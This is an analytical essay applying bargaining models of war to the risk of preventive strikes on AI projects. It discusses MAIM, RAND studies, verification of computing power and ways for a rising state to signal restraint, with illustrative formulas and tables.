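The dispute over nuclear deterrence suggests a simple way to build an estimate. Let *s* be the chance that, by the end of the shift, the rising state could disarm its rival or block its retaliation. Let *v* be its chance of winning a war if it could, and *w* its chance if it could not. Then:

**final *p* = *s* × *v* + (1 − *s*) × *w***

The table applies this to two nuclear powers that start with even chances. The figures are illustrative, and no dataset provides a value for *s*.

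| Case | *s* | *v* | *w* | Final *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| High | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The low case assumes that Fearon is right and that the declining state keeps adapting its forces. In this case, AI gives the leader better targeting and cyber operations, which help in a limited war but cannot protect its cities. This seems the most reasonable starting assumption when the leader is months ahead of a large nuclear power.

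In the middle case, the leader stays ahead for several years and some of Pimpale's projects work. Its rival responds slowly, and nobody can be confident that enough of the rival's weapons would survive. The one-in-four chance is a judgement about how much weight the reply to Fearon deserves.

The high case requires a long lead, much cheaper military production, a rival that fails to find or adopt countermeasures, and a plan that works the first time the leader tries it. Most of these conditions are unnecessary against a country without nuclear weapons. There is no nuclear retaliation to block, so *s* is 1, and a large lead in AI could bring *p* close to *v*.

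Suppose *v* and *w* are as in the middle case, the whole shift takes a year, δ is 0.96 and the declining state makes the offers. If war would always destroy a fifth of all benefits, an attack is rational only if *s*, the probability that the declining state will lose its second strike, exceeds about 52%. If a war against a disarmed rival would destroy only 5%, the threshold falls to about 34%. If war would destroy half of all benefits as long as the second strike survived, the threshold rises to about 80%.

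## Estimating what an attack would cost and whether it would stop the shift

The tests so far treat an attack as a war that one side wins for good, preventing the shift in power. A government that attacked an AI project would probably achieve much less. It might destroy buildings and chips while the rival's researchers, methods and copies of its trained models survived elsewhere. Unless the attacker also conquered the country or replaced its government, the project could restart.

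The government therefore needs to estimate how long an attack would delay the shift and how likely the attack is to start a larger war, as well as *d*, the share of benefits that a war would destroy.

### Why a strike might only buy time

A trained AI model survives a strike if a single copy of its weights exists elsewhere. Much of the knowledge needed to build the next model is held by people who may be far from the data centre. Chips are harder to replace. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that few companies can make the most advanced ones and that large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

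The length of the delay therefore depends mostly on how quickly the rival could replace its lost chips or move the work to other chips. A country with one large data centre and no access to foreign chips might lose years. A country with dozens of commercial data centres might lose only months, especially if AI already did much of its research and could help with the recovery. Past strikes on nuclear programmes offer some evidence about rebuilding, but the comparison is limited because AI software, unlike a uranium enrichment plant, can be backed up elsewhere.

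### What changes when war is a series of battles

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) identify a gap in the commitment-problem explanation of war. If two states fight because neither can trust the other's promises, the fighting must solve that problem, or they would have no reason to stop. Total victory solves it, but most wars end without one. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended in a settlement while both sides could still fight.

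Their model replaces the single lottery with a series of battles. Before each battle, the two sides can divide everything they have and stop. If they fight, both lose resources and one of them may collapse, leaving everything that remains to the other. The dangerous shift in power comes from surprise rather than from a rival's growth. A side that attacks while the other is standing down cannot collapse in that battle, but the side it attacks can.

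Both sides may want peace and still be unable to stop fighting, because each fears an attack as soon as it lowers its guard. Neither can credibly deter such an attack by threatening a long, ruinous war, because both know they would prefer to settle at the next opportunity. Fighting eventually makes peace possible by destroying so much that a surprise attack is no longer tempting.

In a numerical example, two equal states have 30 units of resources each and dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle destroys one unit of each side's resources and has an 18% chance of making one of them collapse. If neither collapses, they fight 12 battles before they can make peace. The fighting destroys 24 units, twice the value of the prize, and each state ends up with 24, including its share of the prize. Either state could have conceded the whole prize at the start and kept its 30 units.

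Peace can hold at that point because a side that launched a surprise attack would face six more battles before the next chance to settle. One battle earlier, peace could not hold, because a surprise attack would lead straight to a settlement.

With an 18% chance of collapse in each battle, only about 9% of these wars would last through all twelve battles and reach the settlement. On average, the war destroys about 14% of the 72 units at stake, but a war that reaches the settlement destroys a third. A government that estimates *d* as a single average may therefore overlook a considerable chance of a much more destructive war.

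A strike on an AI project is more like the first battle in this model than a whole war. The attacker has to consider how the rival would respond and what would eventually lead both sides to stop fighting. Leventoğlu and Slantchev note that surprise often fails to decide a war, as with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973.

AI might also make it harder to stop fighting. In the model, the stakes can only shrink. But if both governments expect AI to create enormous wealth and power, destroying a few data centres does little to reduce the stakes, so there is still a motive for a second strike.

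### What a delay is worth

Suppose a rival's AI is about to reduce a state's share of all benefits from *x* to *y*. A strike would postpone the loss by *m* years, but it has a chance *q* of escalating into a war that leaves both sides with nothing. Without a strike, the state gets *y* a year from now on. With a strike that doesn't escalate, it gets *x* for *m* years and *y* after that. This is worth the same as a constant yearly share of:

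*y* + (1 − δᵐ)(*x* − *y*)

The strike pays if (1 − *q*) times this amount is greater than *y*, which means:

***q* < (1 − δᵐ)(*x* − *y*) / [*y* + (1 − δᵐ)(*x* − *y*)]**

For example, a strike might delay the shift by two years, with δ = 0.96 and a present share of 50%. If the state's share would fall to 5%, waiting is worth 1.25 years of total benefits and a contained strike is worth 2.13, so the state could rationally accept an escalation risk of up to about 41%. If its share would fall only to 30%, waiting is worth 7.5 years and a contained strike 7.89, so it could accept a risk of only about 5%.

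The delay is worth about twice as much in the first case, 0.88 years of benefits compared with 0.39. But most of the difference arises because a state that expects to keep 30% has six times as much to lose from escalation as one that expects to keep 5%.

The table gives the highest escalation risk that such a state could accept. These are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Length of the delay | Share would fall to 5% | Share would fall to 15% | Share would fall to 30% |
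|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| Two years | 41% | 15% | 5% |
| Five years | 62% | 30% | 11% |
| Ten years | 75% | 44% | 18% |
| Permanent | 90% | 70% | 40% |

How the weaker side expects to be treated matters at least as much here as how fast power shifts. If the fall from 50% to 5% took ten years instead of happening at once, the acceptable risk for a two-year delay would drop from 41% to about 17%. That is still more than three times the acceptable risk for a sudden fall to 30%.

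In the earlier illustration with *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.2, the declining state could keep 28% if it made the offers but only 8% if the rising state did. The acceptable risk for a two-year delay is about 6% in the first case and 29% in the second, even though the rival is equally strong in both. A promise of good treatment could therefore make an attack much less likely, if the declining state had reason to believe it.

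When a strike only delays the shift by two years, a patient state has less reason to attack because it cares more about what comes afterwards. Patience had the opposite effect in the one-step test, where victory was permanent. For the state that expects to fall to 5%, the acceptable risk drops from 41% to 15% if δ is 0.99, and rises to 76% if δ is 0.8. A leader who mainly wants to avoid defeat while still in office might therefore find a short delay very attractive.

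The illustration assumes that the rival would not retaliate later by offering worse terms, which favours the attacker. If a state could have kept 30% and the strike reduced that to 28%, the strike would leave it worse off even with no risk of escalation. A state that expects 5% has less to lose from such retaliation, and could accept an escalation risk of about 13% even if the strike cut its later share to 2%.

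A delay is worth more if the state can use the time. Suppose two years would give the state that expects 30% of all benefits an even chance of catching up and keeping half of them permanently. The risk it could accept would then rise from 5% to 26%. A government considering a strike should therefore decide what it would do with the delay before deciding whether to attack.

A state might also strike again whenever the project recovered. If each strike carried a 10% risk of escalation, a state that expected to fall to 5% would do better to strike every two years than only once. But it would then have about a 65% chance of causing a catastrophic war within twenty years.

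All these figures assume that an escalated war would leave the attacker with nothing. If it would instead leave the attacker with an expected 10%, as when *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.8, a state facing a fall to 5% would prefer even an escalated war to accepting its decline, so the risk of escalation would not restrain it at all.

### Who would attack, and why

The attacker in these examples is a country that is falling behind. However, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

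Their study, which RAND also presents under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios. Its framework uses four variables, quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, that correspond closely to the quantities in the illustration.

| Variable in the RAND study | Where it enters the illustration |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | The fall from *x* to *y*, and how soon it happens |
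| How well different preventive strategies would work | The delay, *m* |
| What those strategies would cost | The escalation risk, *q*, and any direct losses |
| Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands | The share they expect to keep, *y* |

The finding about monopolies seems to conflict with the arithmetic. A monopolist whose share would fall from 90% to 50% has a lot to lose, and it could accept an escalation risk of only about 6% for a two-year delay. To be more likely to attack than a laggard, it would have to expect its attack to be much safer or more effective than the laggard's.

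A state with a monopoly on AGI might well expect a lower risk of escalation than a laggard would. It could have better intelligence and better defences against retaliation, while a laggard would be attacking a country that was already pulling ahead. The monopolist would also know from its own experience what AGI could do. If its advantage were great enough to push the risk of escalation below 6%, its rivals' attempts to catch up could provoke an attack.

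According to Import AI, the study finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. This creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, according to the newsletter, because warning leaders about how powerful AI may become could help them prepare but could also persuade them that they need to attack.

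Karl Mueller warns, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, that even a mistaken fear that a rival was about to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike could provoke an attack. Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders don't yet have such fears. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Stokes's report for CNAS similarly found that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide AI development in China the way it does in Silicon Valley. Those views could change quickly if one country demonstrated a major military use of AI.

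### Threatening sabotage to deter a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments use the threat of an attack to prevent the shift from starting. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that sought lasting dominance through AI could expect its rivals to disable the project. They would have reason to do so even if they doubted the state could control its AI, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten them too.

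The response could range from covert interference to open attack, though Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They believe the standoff already exists by default because a large AI project is much easier to disrupt than to protect. A data centre deep underground, for example, could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could interfere before it was finished.

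Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to keep the standoff from turning into war. Governments should make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and they should build large data centres away from cities. Inspections could help governments distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, to protect the host country's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that fear of sabotage will give states a reason to accept verification.

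The delay illustration shows that threatening a single act of sabotage would do little to deter the rising state's bid. If a shift would give that state another 45% of all benefits, the gain is worth 11.25 years of total benefits at δ = 0.96. A two-year delay would reduce that gain by only 0.88 years' worth, or about 8%. To deter the bid, rivals would have to be able to disrupt the project repeatedly or threaten something else the state valued.

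In a RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal, and Mazarr has since summarised their objections. They doubt that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state might also be able to block the attack if it reached superintelligence first, which gives it a reason to hurry.

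Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial reply: an attacker wouldn't need to destroy a country's whole AI industry. Disrupting its most advanced project might be enough, and that might not require physical strikes. This argument is convincing while the most advanced work depends on a few huge data centres, but it would be much weaker if the work could move easily among many smaller ones.

Knowing when to act is a harder problem for MAIM. Mazarr argues that superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps, with no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. In the illustration, a state that is certain its share will fall from 50% to 5% can accept a 41% risk of escalation for a two-year delay. If there is an even chance that its share would have stayed at 50%, the acceptable risk falls to about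 6%, because the state has much more to lose.

Inspections would help, but a state might refuse them or hide its most important work. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Sarah Kreps says she thinks a long period of ambiguity before AGI is more dangerous than AGI's arrival. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable because each side would know where the other stood. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. The two views are compatible if openness reduces the danger and speed increases it, but countries in a race have strong reasons to keep secrets.

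Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Cold War deterrence rested on each side's secure second strike, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first on uncertain evidence. The RAND critics feared this would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Clear warnings and inspections could reduce that danger. Hendrycks and colleagues would argue that the alternatives are worse, because nobody could verify a voluntary pause and a national project to win the race would provoke rivals anyway.

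MAIM is more persuasive as a warning about what rivals might do than as a plan for stability. Its threat is most credible when a project seems likely to leave other states with almost nothing. If those states expect tolerable treatment, even a small risk of escalation outweighs the benefit of a short delay, so the rising state has reason to doubt that they would carry out the threat.

### Making an attack less useful and less tempting

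*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI whatever course it takes. The strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without aiming to win the race to AGI or slow it. It draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

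Making American AI more resilient would reduce a rival's incentive to attack it. If a strike would delay American AI by six months instead of two years, a rival that expected its share to fall from 50% to 5% could accept an escalation risk of at most 15%, down from 41%.

Better countermeasures would reduce the American incentive to attack by about the same amount, because the country would lose less if a rival reached AGI first. If the United States expected to keep 15% instead of 5% in that case, the risk it could accept for a two-year delay would also fall from 41% to about 15%.

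Mazarr proposes a related strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about AI, and keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind. They would also prepare their societies for AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological attacks and accidents. Mazarr considers such accumulating dangers more likely than a sudden bid for domination.

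This strategy depends partly on AI's military and economic effects arriving gradually. A gradual arrival is more plausible for factories and for scientific discoveries that need testing than for software. If the forecasts of very powerful AI during 2027 are right, there will also be much less time to build resilience than in a gradual transition.

Rideout and MAIM differ on whether states should protect their AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller see protection as stabilising. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that it would let a state seek dominance without worrying about sabotage, so they recommend agreements not to fortify data centres. They compare these agreements to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences.

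Both could be right at different times. Once two countries have resilient AI industries, neither gains much from attacking the other. But while one is still building its defences, the other can see that its chance to strike is disappearing. Building defences can therefore create a new commitment problem, unless both countries build them at a similar pace or accept limits on what the protected facilities do.

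Threats of retaliation are another way to discourage an attack. Mueller's earlier work, as summarised by Perry World House and RAND, divides the options into protection, punishment and positive inducements, such as sharing technology. Punishment works best against an obvious attack. If a training run failed because of covert interference, the victim might be unable to prove who was responsible, or even that anyone was, so an attacker might expect a low risk of escalation. But a government that blamed another country for an accident could start a conflict by mistake.

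### Stokes's proposal to test when to intervene

In the CNAS report, Stokes recommended that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes also recommended talks with China about AGI, better ways of tracking progress towards it, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China builds it first. Successful copying could reduce the shift in power without destroying anything, though trying to steal the technology might also provoke retaliation.

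Press coverage focused on military strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, mocked the idea as a plan to beat the competition by bombing it and doubted that AGI was possible. Wilkins also quoted Stokes's view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes's report calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

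Chinese media reacted angrily to the proposal. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the news site known in English as Guancha, reported criticism of it as "reckless in the extreme". The article said the report used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure and pushed technological competition towards open war. 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a Chinese video report featuring the Shanghai AI researcher Peng Jiahao, attributed such talk to American anxiety in its headline.

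An exercise could still be useful because it could force officials to estimate how long a strike would delay China and how China would respond. It might show that no available attack was worth the risk. But if China learned of the planning, it could disperse its AI facilities, which would shorten any delay. It could also come to expect worse treatment from a stronger United States, which would strengthen its own motive to attack.

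The result would also depend on what participants believed about AGI beforehand. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after a breakthrough in AI. Participants recommended a more aggressive response if they thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first. To carry out that response in time, they would have had to bypass the government's normal procedures, so officials would have had fewer chances to discover that a strike would delay the rival by only a few months.

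## Checking whether the rising state could hold back, and whether its rival could tell

The tests so far assume that neither state controls the path of *p*. But governments and companies decide how many chips to buy, which models to train and what to use them for. A state that foresees that its rise will lead to war could presumably choose to rise more slowly, or less far.

### Trading away part of the shift

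*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) argues that if a fast shift would cause a war that leaves both sides worse off, the rising state should give up some of its future strength now. Scrapping a weapons programme is more convincing than promising to behave well later, because it limits how strong the state will become.

In Chadefaux's model, two states bargain over two periods. If they can divide only territory, a large enough shift in power causes war. If they can also divide military resources, each state's share determines its chance of winning in the next period, and the states never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

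In the running example, the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.5 to 0.9 in a year, with *d* = 0.2 and δ = 0.96. To avoid war, it would have to stop at about 0.78 if the declining state makes the offers, or at about 0.53, giving up nearly the whole rise, if it makes the demands itself. In both cases it would get the equivalent of 15 years of benefits, compared with 10 from a war, because its rival gets only what fighting would have brought and the rising state keeps everything that war would have destroyed.

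The rising state could also make the same total gain more slowly. Spreading the 40 points evenly over five years would be slow enough if the declining state makes the offers. If the rising state makes the demands, the rise would have to take about eleven years, starting at three points a year and speeding up slightly.

States have made bargains of this kind. Chadefaux's examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones were scrapped, and the European Coal and Steel Community, which put two industries essential to war under a shared authority. That authority could fine members but could not physically stop them from breaking the rules. It improved security mainly by providing early warning, since a country that kept breaking the rules would reveal its intentions.

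These cases show that states can negotiate over power, though it's hard to know whether any of them prevented a war. Chadefaux adds that many successes may be invisible, because a state that expects a hostile reaction may decide not to build a fleet.

### When the bargain fails

The peaceful result depends on the rising state being able to hand over the right amount of strength. Some kinds of strength, such as knowledge, training and morale, are almost impossible to hand over. Chadefaux doesn't think this rules out the peaceful result, because these strengths usually need material resources to be of any use, and a state can give up those resources.

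The same reasoning applies to AI. A country can't unlearn a training method, but the method needs chips. Suppose, for illustration, that military strength from AI is proportional to the square root of the product of chips and software. If software becomes four times as good, the country has to cut its chips to a quarter to keep its strength the same. A fixed limit on chips would therefore allow its power to rise steadily as software improved.

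Another difficulty is that giving up AI chips would sacrifice wealth as well as military strength, because the chips also run businesses and laboratories. The basic model assumes that military resources have no other use. Chadefaux shows that when the same asset provides both income and power, bargaining can fail if the rising state is less patient than its rival. The rising state has to make large concessions now in return for later benefits, and an impatient government won't do that. If autocrats are generally more patient, the most dangerous pair would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. That might describe China and the United States in an AI race that America was winning, but Chadefaux warns that a government's patience is hard to observe.

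Other countries also complicate the bargain. If the United States limited its AI to reassure Russia, it would become weaker relative to China. In Chadefaux's three-country model, this loss can be large enough that a rising state would rather fight one rival than become weaker relative to another.

A leader who makes concessions may also face trouble at home. In 1930 an assassin shot the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi after his government signed a treaty limiting its navy. Even a willing leader can't bind a successor, so a limit that takes ten years to carry out may have to survive several governments.

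### Whether an AI threshold could wreck a gradual deal

A bargain over chips resembles Fearon's 1996 model of states bargaining over territory that is itself a source of strength. In that model, as Powell explains, each year's demand leaves the rival indifferent between giving way and fighting. If war destroys a share *d* of all benefits, the demand satisfies:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) = (1 − δ)(1 − *h*) + δ(1 − *p*′)(1 − *d*)

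Here *h* is the share the rising state would hold after the concession, and *p*′ is the chance of winning that would come with that share. The left side is what the declining state would get each year from fighting now. The right side combines what it keeps this year with what it could get by fighting next year.

Suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and both start with half. With *d* = 0.2 and δ = 0.96, the rising state first demands only half a percentage point of the territory. After that, the declining state loses about 1% of its remaining share each year, so it takes about 70 years to lose half of what it had. The two states never fight, but one slowly loses almost everything. The peace also depends on both being equally patient, as Chadefaux points out.

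A sudden jump in power can break this arrangement. The earlier figure of 25 percentage points applies only when the state making the concession also sets the terms. Powell shows that when the rising state sets them, a jump of almost any size can break the arrangement if both states are patient. In this illustration, slightly more than half a percentage point would be enough.

However, the rising state could stop just short of the threshold, and it will unless it would rather fight than stay there. In the example, it would stop because it already has half the territory and war would give it the equivalent of only 40%. A limit set below a dangerous threshold can therefore last if the state that accepts it is reasonably content with what it has.

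Chips and training runs are easy to divide into small amounts, so two governments could raise a limit gradually. That would help only if a slightly larger training run didn't move *p* a long way. METR's time horizons have grown fairly steadily, and Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, which both count against a jump. But steadily improving sensors could still cause a sudden military change once they could find a rival's submarines. Fully automating AI research might be another threshold. It would speed up later progress more than it would immediately raise *p*, but the rising state might be impossible to stop after that.

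Nobody knows where such thresholds lie. Suppose both governments expect a 40-point jump at one of the next ten increases in the limit, each equally likely. The first increase has a 10% chance of causing the jump, so the expected rise is four points. With one increase a year, that already exceeds the three-point limit that applies when the rising state makes the demands. Each harmless increase makes the next one more likely to cause the jump, and if nine pass without it, the tenth is certain to cause it, although most people would probably find such a run reassuring.

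### Why hidden investment is more dangerous than open investment

Giving up strength reassures a rival only if the rival can see it happen, and a 2014 model by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro centres on this problem. Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that they start from the observation that most shifts large and fast enough to cause war come from decisions to build up military strength. Japan and West Germany grew quickly in the 1980s without alarming the United States, because neither chose to build a powerful military or nuclear weapons.

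In the model, one state decides whether to invest in military strength, and a second state, which is stronger for now, decides whether to attack. The investment takes time to shift power. During the delay, the stronger state receives a signal about whether its rival has invested, and it can attack before the shift happens.

If the stronger state can see perfectly whether its rival is investing in power, there is no war. Suppose the investment would transfer benefits worth ten years' total output from the stronger state to its rival, and the stronger state would lose the equivalent of four years' output by striking to prevent this. It would strike if it saw the investment, and the rival knows this, so it doesn't invest. If the stronger state would lose more from striking than from the shift, it would let the shift happen, and again there would be no war. As Kocher puts it, the familiar commitment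 problem never causes war when power comes from fully visible investments with a delayed return.

A weak signal changes this because the rival might get away with investing. Let *e* be the chance that the stronger state detects an investment, and assume it never gets a false alarm. Let *G* be the benefits the shift would transfer, *K* the cost of investing and *L* the rival's loss if it suffers a strike. If the stronger state attacks only when it has evidence, its rival will invest unless:

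***e* ≥ (*G* − *K*)/(*G* + *L*)**

With *G* = 10, *K* = 1 and *L* = 5, the chance of detection has to be at least 60%. (This is a simplified version of the problem, and the numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.)

If detection is worse than that, neither side can settle on a predictable policy. If the rival always invested, the stronger state would always strike, but if it never invested, the stronger state would have no reason to strike and investing would become tempting again. So the rival invests some of the time, and the stronger state sometimes attacks without evidence of investment.

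A strike is worthwhile for the stronger state when the chance that its rival has invested is above *W*/*G*, where *W* is what the state loses by striking successfully and *G* is the loss the strike averts. If *W* is four years, the threshold is 40%. A less effective strike raises the threshold, to 80% if it averts only half the loss.

Debs and Monteiro therefore find that better strikes make mistaken strikes more likely. The table shows the example with a 30% chance of detection.

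| Cost of a successful strike (years of benefits) | How often the rival invests | How sure the attacker has to be | Share of strikes without evidence that hit a state that did not invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 14% | 10% | 90% |

When a strike would do the attacker little harm, most rivals are afraid to invest, so most of the rivals the stronger state suspects have not invested. Yet it has to keep attacking fairly often, because its rival would start investing if it stopped. In all three rows, it attacks about 82% of the time when it has seen nothing suspicious. That rate falls to 60% if the chance of detection rises from 30% to 50%, and to zero if that chance reaches 60%.

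Debs and Monteiro applied the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Kocher applied it to China and reached a fairly comforting conclusion, because China had acquired nuclear weapons in 1964 and couldn't shift power that way again. The other obvious way for it to shift power quickly was to build a navy that could operate worldwide, which would take decades and be easy to see.

A shift in power caused by AI might be fast and hard to see. A new data centre takes years to build, but a government could switch an existing one from commercial work to military research within days, leaving a rival very little time to act before the switch took effect. The model also assumes that the stronger state can stop the shift by striking. A strike on a large AI industry might only delay it, which would weaken deterrence even with perfect information.

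Commercial profits make AI investment harder to deter. If a state also gained ten years' worth of benefits from the investment, without taking anything from anyone else, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 60% to 76%. Its rival might see all the chips without knowing whether they were being used to build a weapon or a commercial product.

### Which parts of an AI project a rival can see

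Brundage, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, considers computing power the most promising thing to monitor. A handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands produce most of the world's advanced chips, and large training clusters use a lot of electricity. But a country can use a data centre abroad, and knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for.

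Kreps, in the same collection, stresses how much progress takes place inside datasets, private code and computing clusters, where outsiders can't easily assess it.

| Part of the project | What a rival can probably see | What probably stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production and most large sales | Smuggled chips, and who is renting the rest |
| Data centres | Construction and electricity use | Whether the work is civilian or military |
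| Training methods | Published research | Unpublished methods that get more from each chip |
| Trained models | Public releases and test results | Unreleased models, and changes to released ones |
| Military use | Large new weapons | New software in weapons that already exist |

The visible parts of AI development are mostly the slow and expensive ones. That helps a rival keep track while progress depends on new data centres, but it helps much less if better software could produce a large gain on existing chips. In that case, a government watching from outside might see nothing unusual until *p* rose sharply.

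Brundage thinks checking every AI system is infeasible but checking the most advanced ones is possible. He suggests accounting for how companies and countries use their computing power until only an acceptably small amount remains unexplained. Special hardware could help by confirming particular facts about an AI system without revealing the rest. These methods need research and negotiation, as did past arms-control agreements that relied on verification, which took years.

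Two other contributors to the collection, Vaynman and Volpe, argue that inspections thorough enough to separate military from civilian AI would expose too many secrets. Instead of trying to control AI itself, they propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel and make military systems recognisably different, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. In Debs and Monteiro's model, this would improve the signal. It might work well for drones, but a state planning to surprise its rivals would have a strong incentive to leave the watermark off.

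### How a state could show restraint

The rising state might refuse to limit its AI but try to show that it won't use it to destroy anyone's independence. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this and identify two obstacles that ordinary diplomacy doesn't remove. First, what a country would lose by breaking its word may seem large today but trivial once AI has made the country vastly richer and stronger. Second, a government that is sincere now may want different things once it has overwhelming power, or voters may replace it with one that wants different things.

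The first obstacle rules out some traditional signals. A state can show resolve by spending money to mobilise its army, since a bluffing state would be less willing to pay. Spending money doesn't show restraint in the same way, because a state that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful state would, and so would be at least as willing to pay.

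A useful signal therefore has to increase the penalty for aggression itself. Breaking a public promise damages a country's reputation, but American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not care what others thought. Patell and Guest see more potential in a deposit that the United States would lose if it attacked. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips.

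The deposit would have to be enormous. In the earlier illustration, taking another 45% of all benefits was worth 11.25 years of total benefits to the rising state, so a deposit worth less than that would not deter a government that cared only about the gain. A very powerful country might also be able to take its chips back by force, although it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival.

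Other measures would be intended to make aggression impossible. Developers could train American AI systems to refuse any request that violated another country's sovereignty, or engineers could design weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Developers can't yet make AI refuse such requests reliably, and someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training. A rival would also need to know that there was no secret model without these limits, and that a restricted model would not help build an unrestricted successor.

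Some weaker measures are available now. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action, and the Defense Department could allow more oversight of secret AI weapons programmes. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were about to arrive. Laws would also need careful wording. A proposed American law from 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might meet neither condition.

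None of this would fully reassure a government that was certain the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and wanted to use it, but most governments will be less certain. In the earlier example of delay, a state that expected its share to fall from 50% to 5% could accept a 41% risk of escalation to gain two years. If it thought there was an even chance that the United States would leave it with 30%, it would accept a risk of only about 13%. The reassurance also needs to last only until the weaker state catches up or the two sides reach a better arrangement.

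Restraint by the government may not be enough if private companies are building the most powerful AI. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival that thinks this way will want to know what the companies are doing, regardless of what the White House promises.

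### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps argues for a faster, more open race because uncertainty makes states assume the worst and prepare for it, which frightens their rivals. Kreps compares the period before AGI with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Speed would help only if governments and companies could follow each other's progress through published tests, disclosures and computing use. AGI might then help by simulating crises and showing leaders how a rival would interpret their actions.

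Kreps acknowledges that transparency creates a dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that doesn't. The hope that AGI would calm crises is speculative, because a government might ignore a simulation or suspect that its rival had tampered with it.

Brundage expects a race to weaken safety and points out that leading AI companies' policies allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. Companies sometimes used to hold a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks. Brundage also fears that the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, leaving no time to develop the hotlines and habits that eventually made the Cold War more stable.

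The models support part of each argument. If uncertainty creates a 5% chance each year of a strike based on weak evidence, the total risk is about 54% over 15 years but only 14% over three, which supports Kreps's argument. But if the same acceleration means that *p* rises by 40 points in three years instead of 15, the yearly rise goes from under three points to more than 13. When the rising state makes the demands, this moves the yearly rise from just below the threshold for war to far above it.

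A short period of uncertainty followed by a slow shift in power would help. Faster AI research could easily bring the opposite, because it would speed up the shift without revealing anything about it. Openness is therefore the more valuable half of Kreps's proposal, and governments could pursue it without speeding up AI research.

Mueller's warning about mistaken fears also applies to the pace of AI, because outsiders will have trouble measuring progress. In the tests for war, *p* should therefore be the declining state's estimate. A rising state gets no benefit from slowing down if no one notices, and it may provoke a strike over something it can't build if its executives keep announcing that superintelligence is months away.

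But leaders may also be calmer than the models suggest. Mueller points out that China might be happy to let American companies develop the technology first and then copy them, believing it would be better at applying the technology. A government with that plan would have much more reason to spy on American laboratories than to destroy them.

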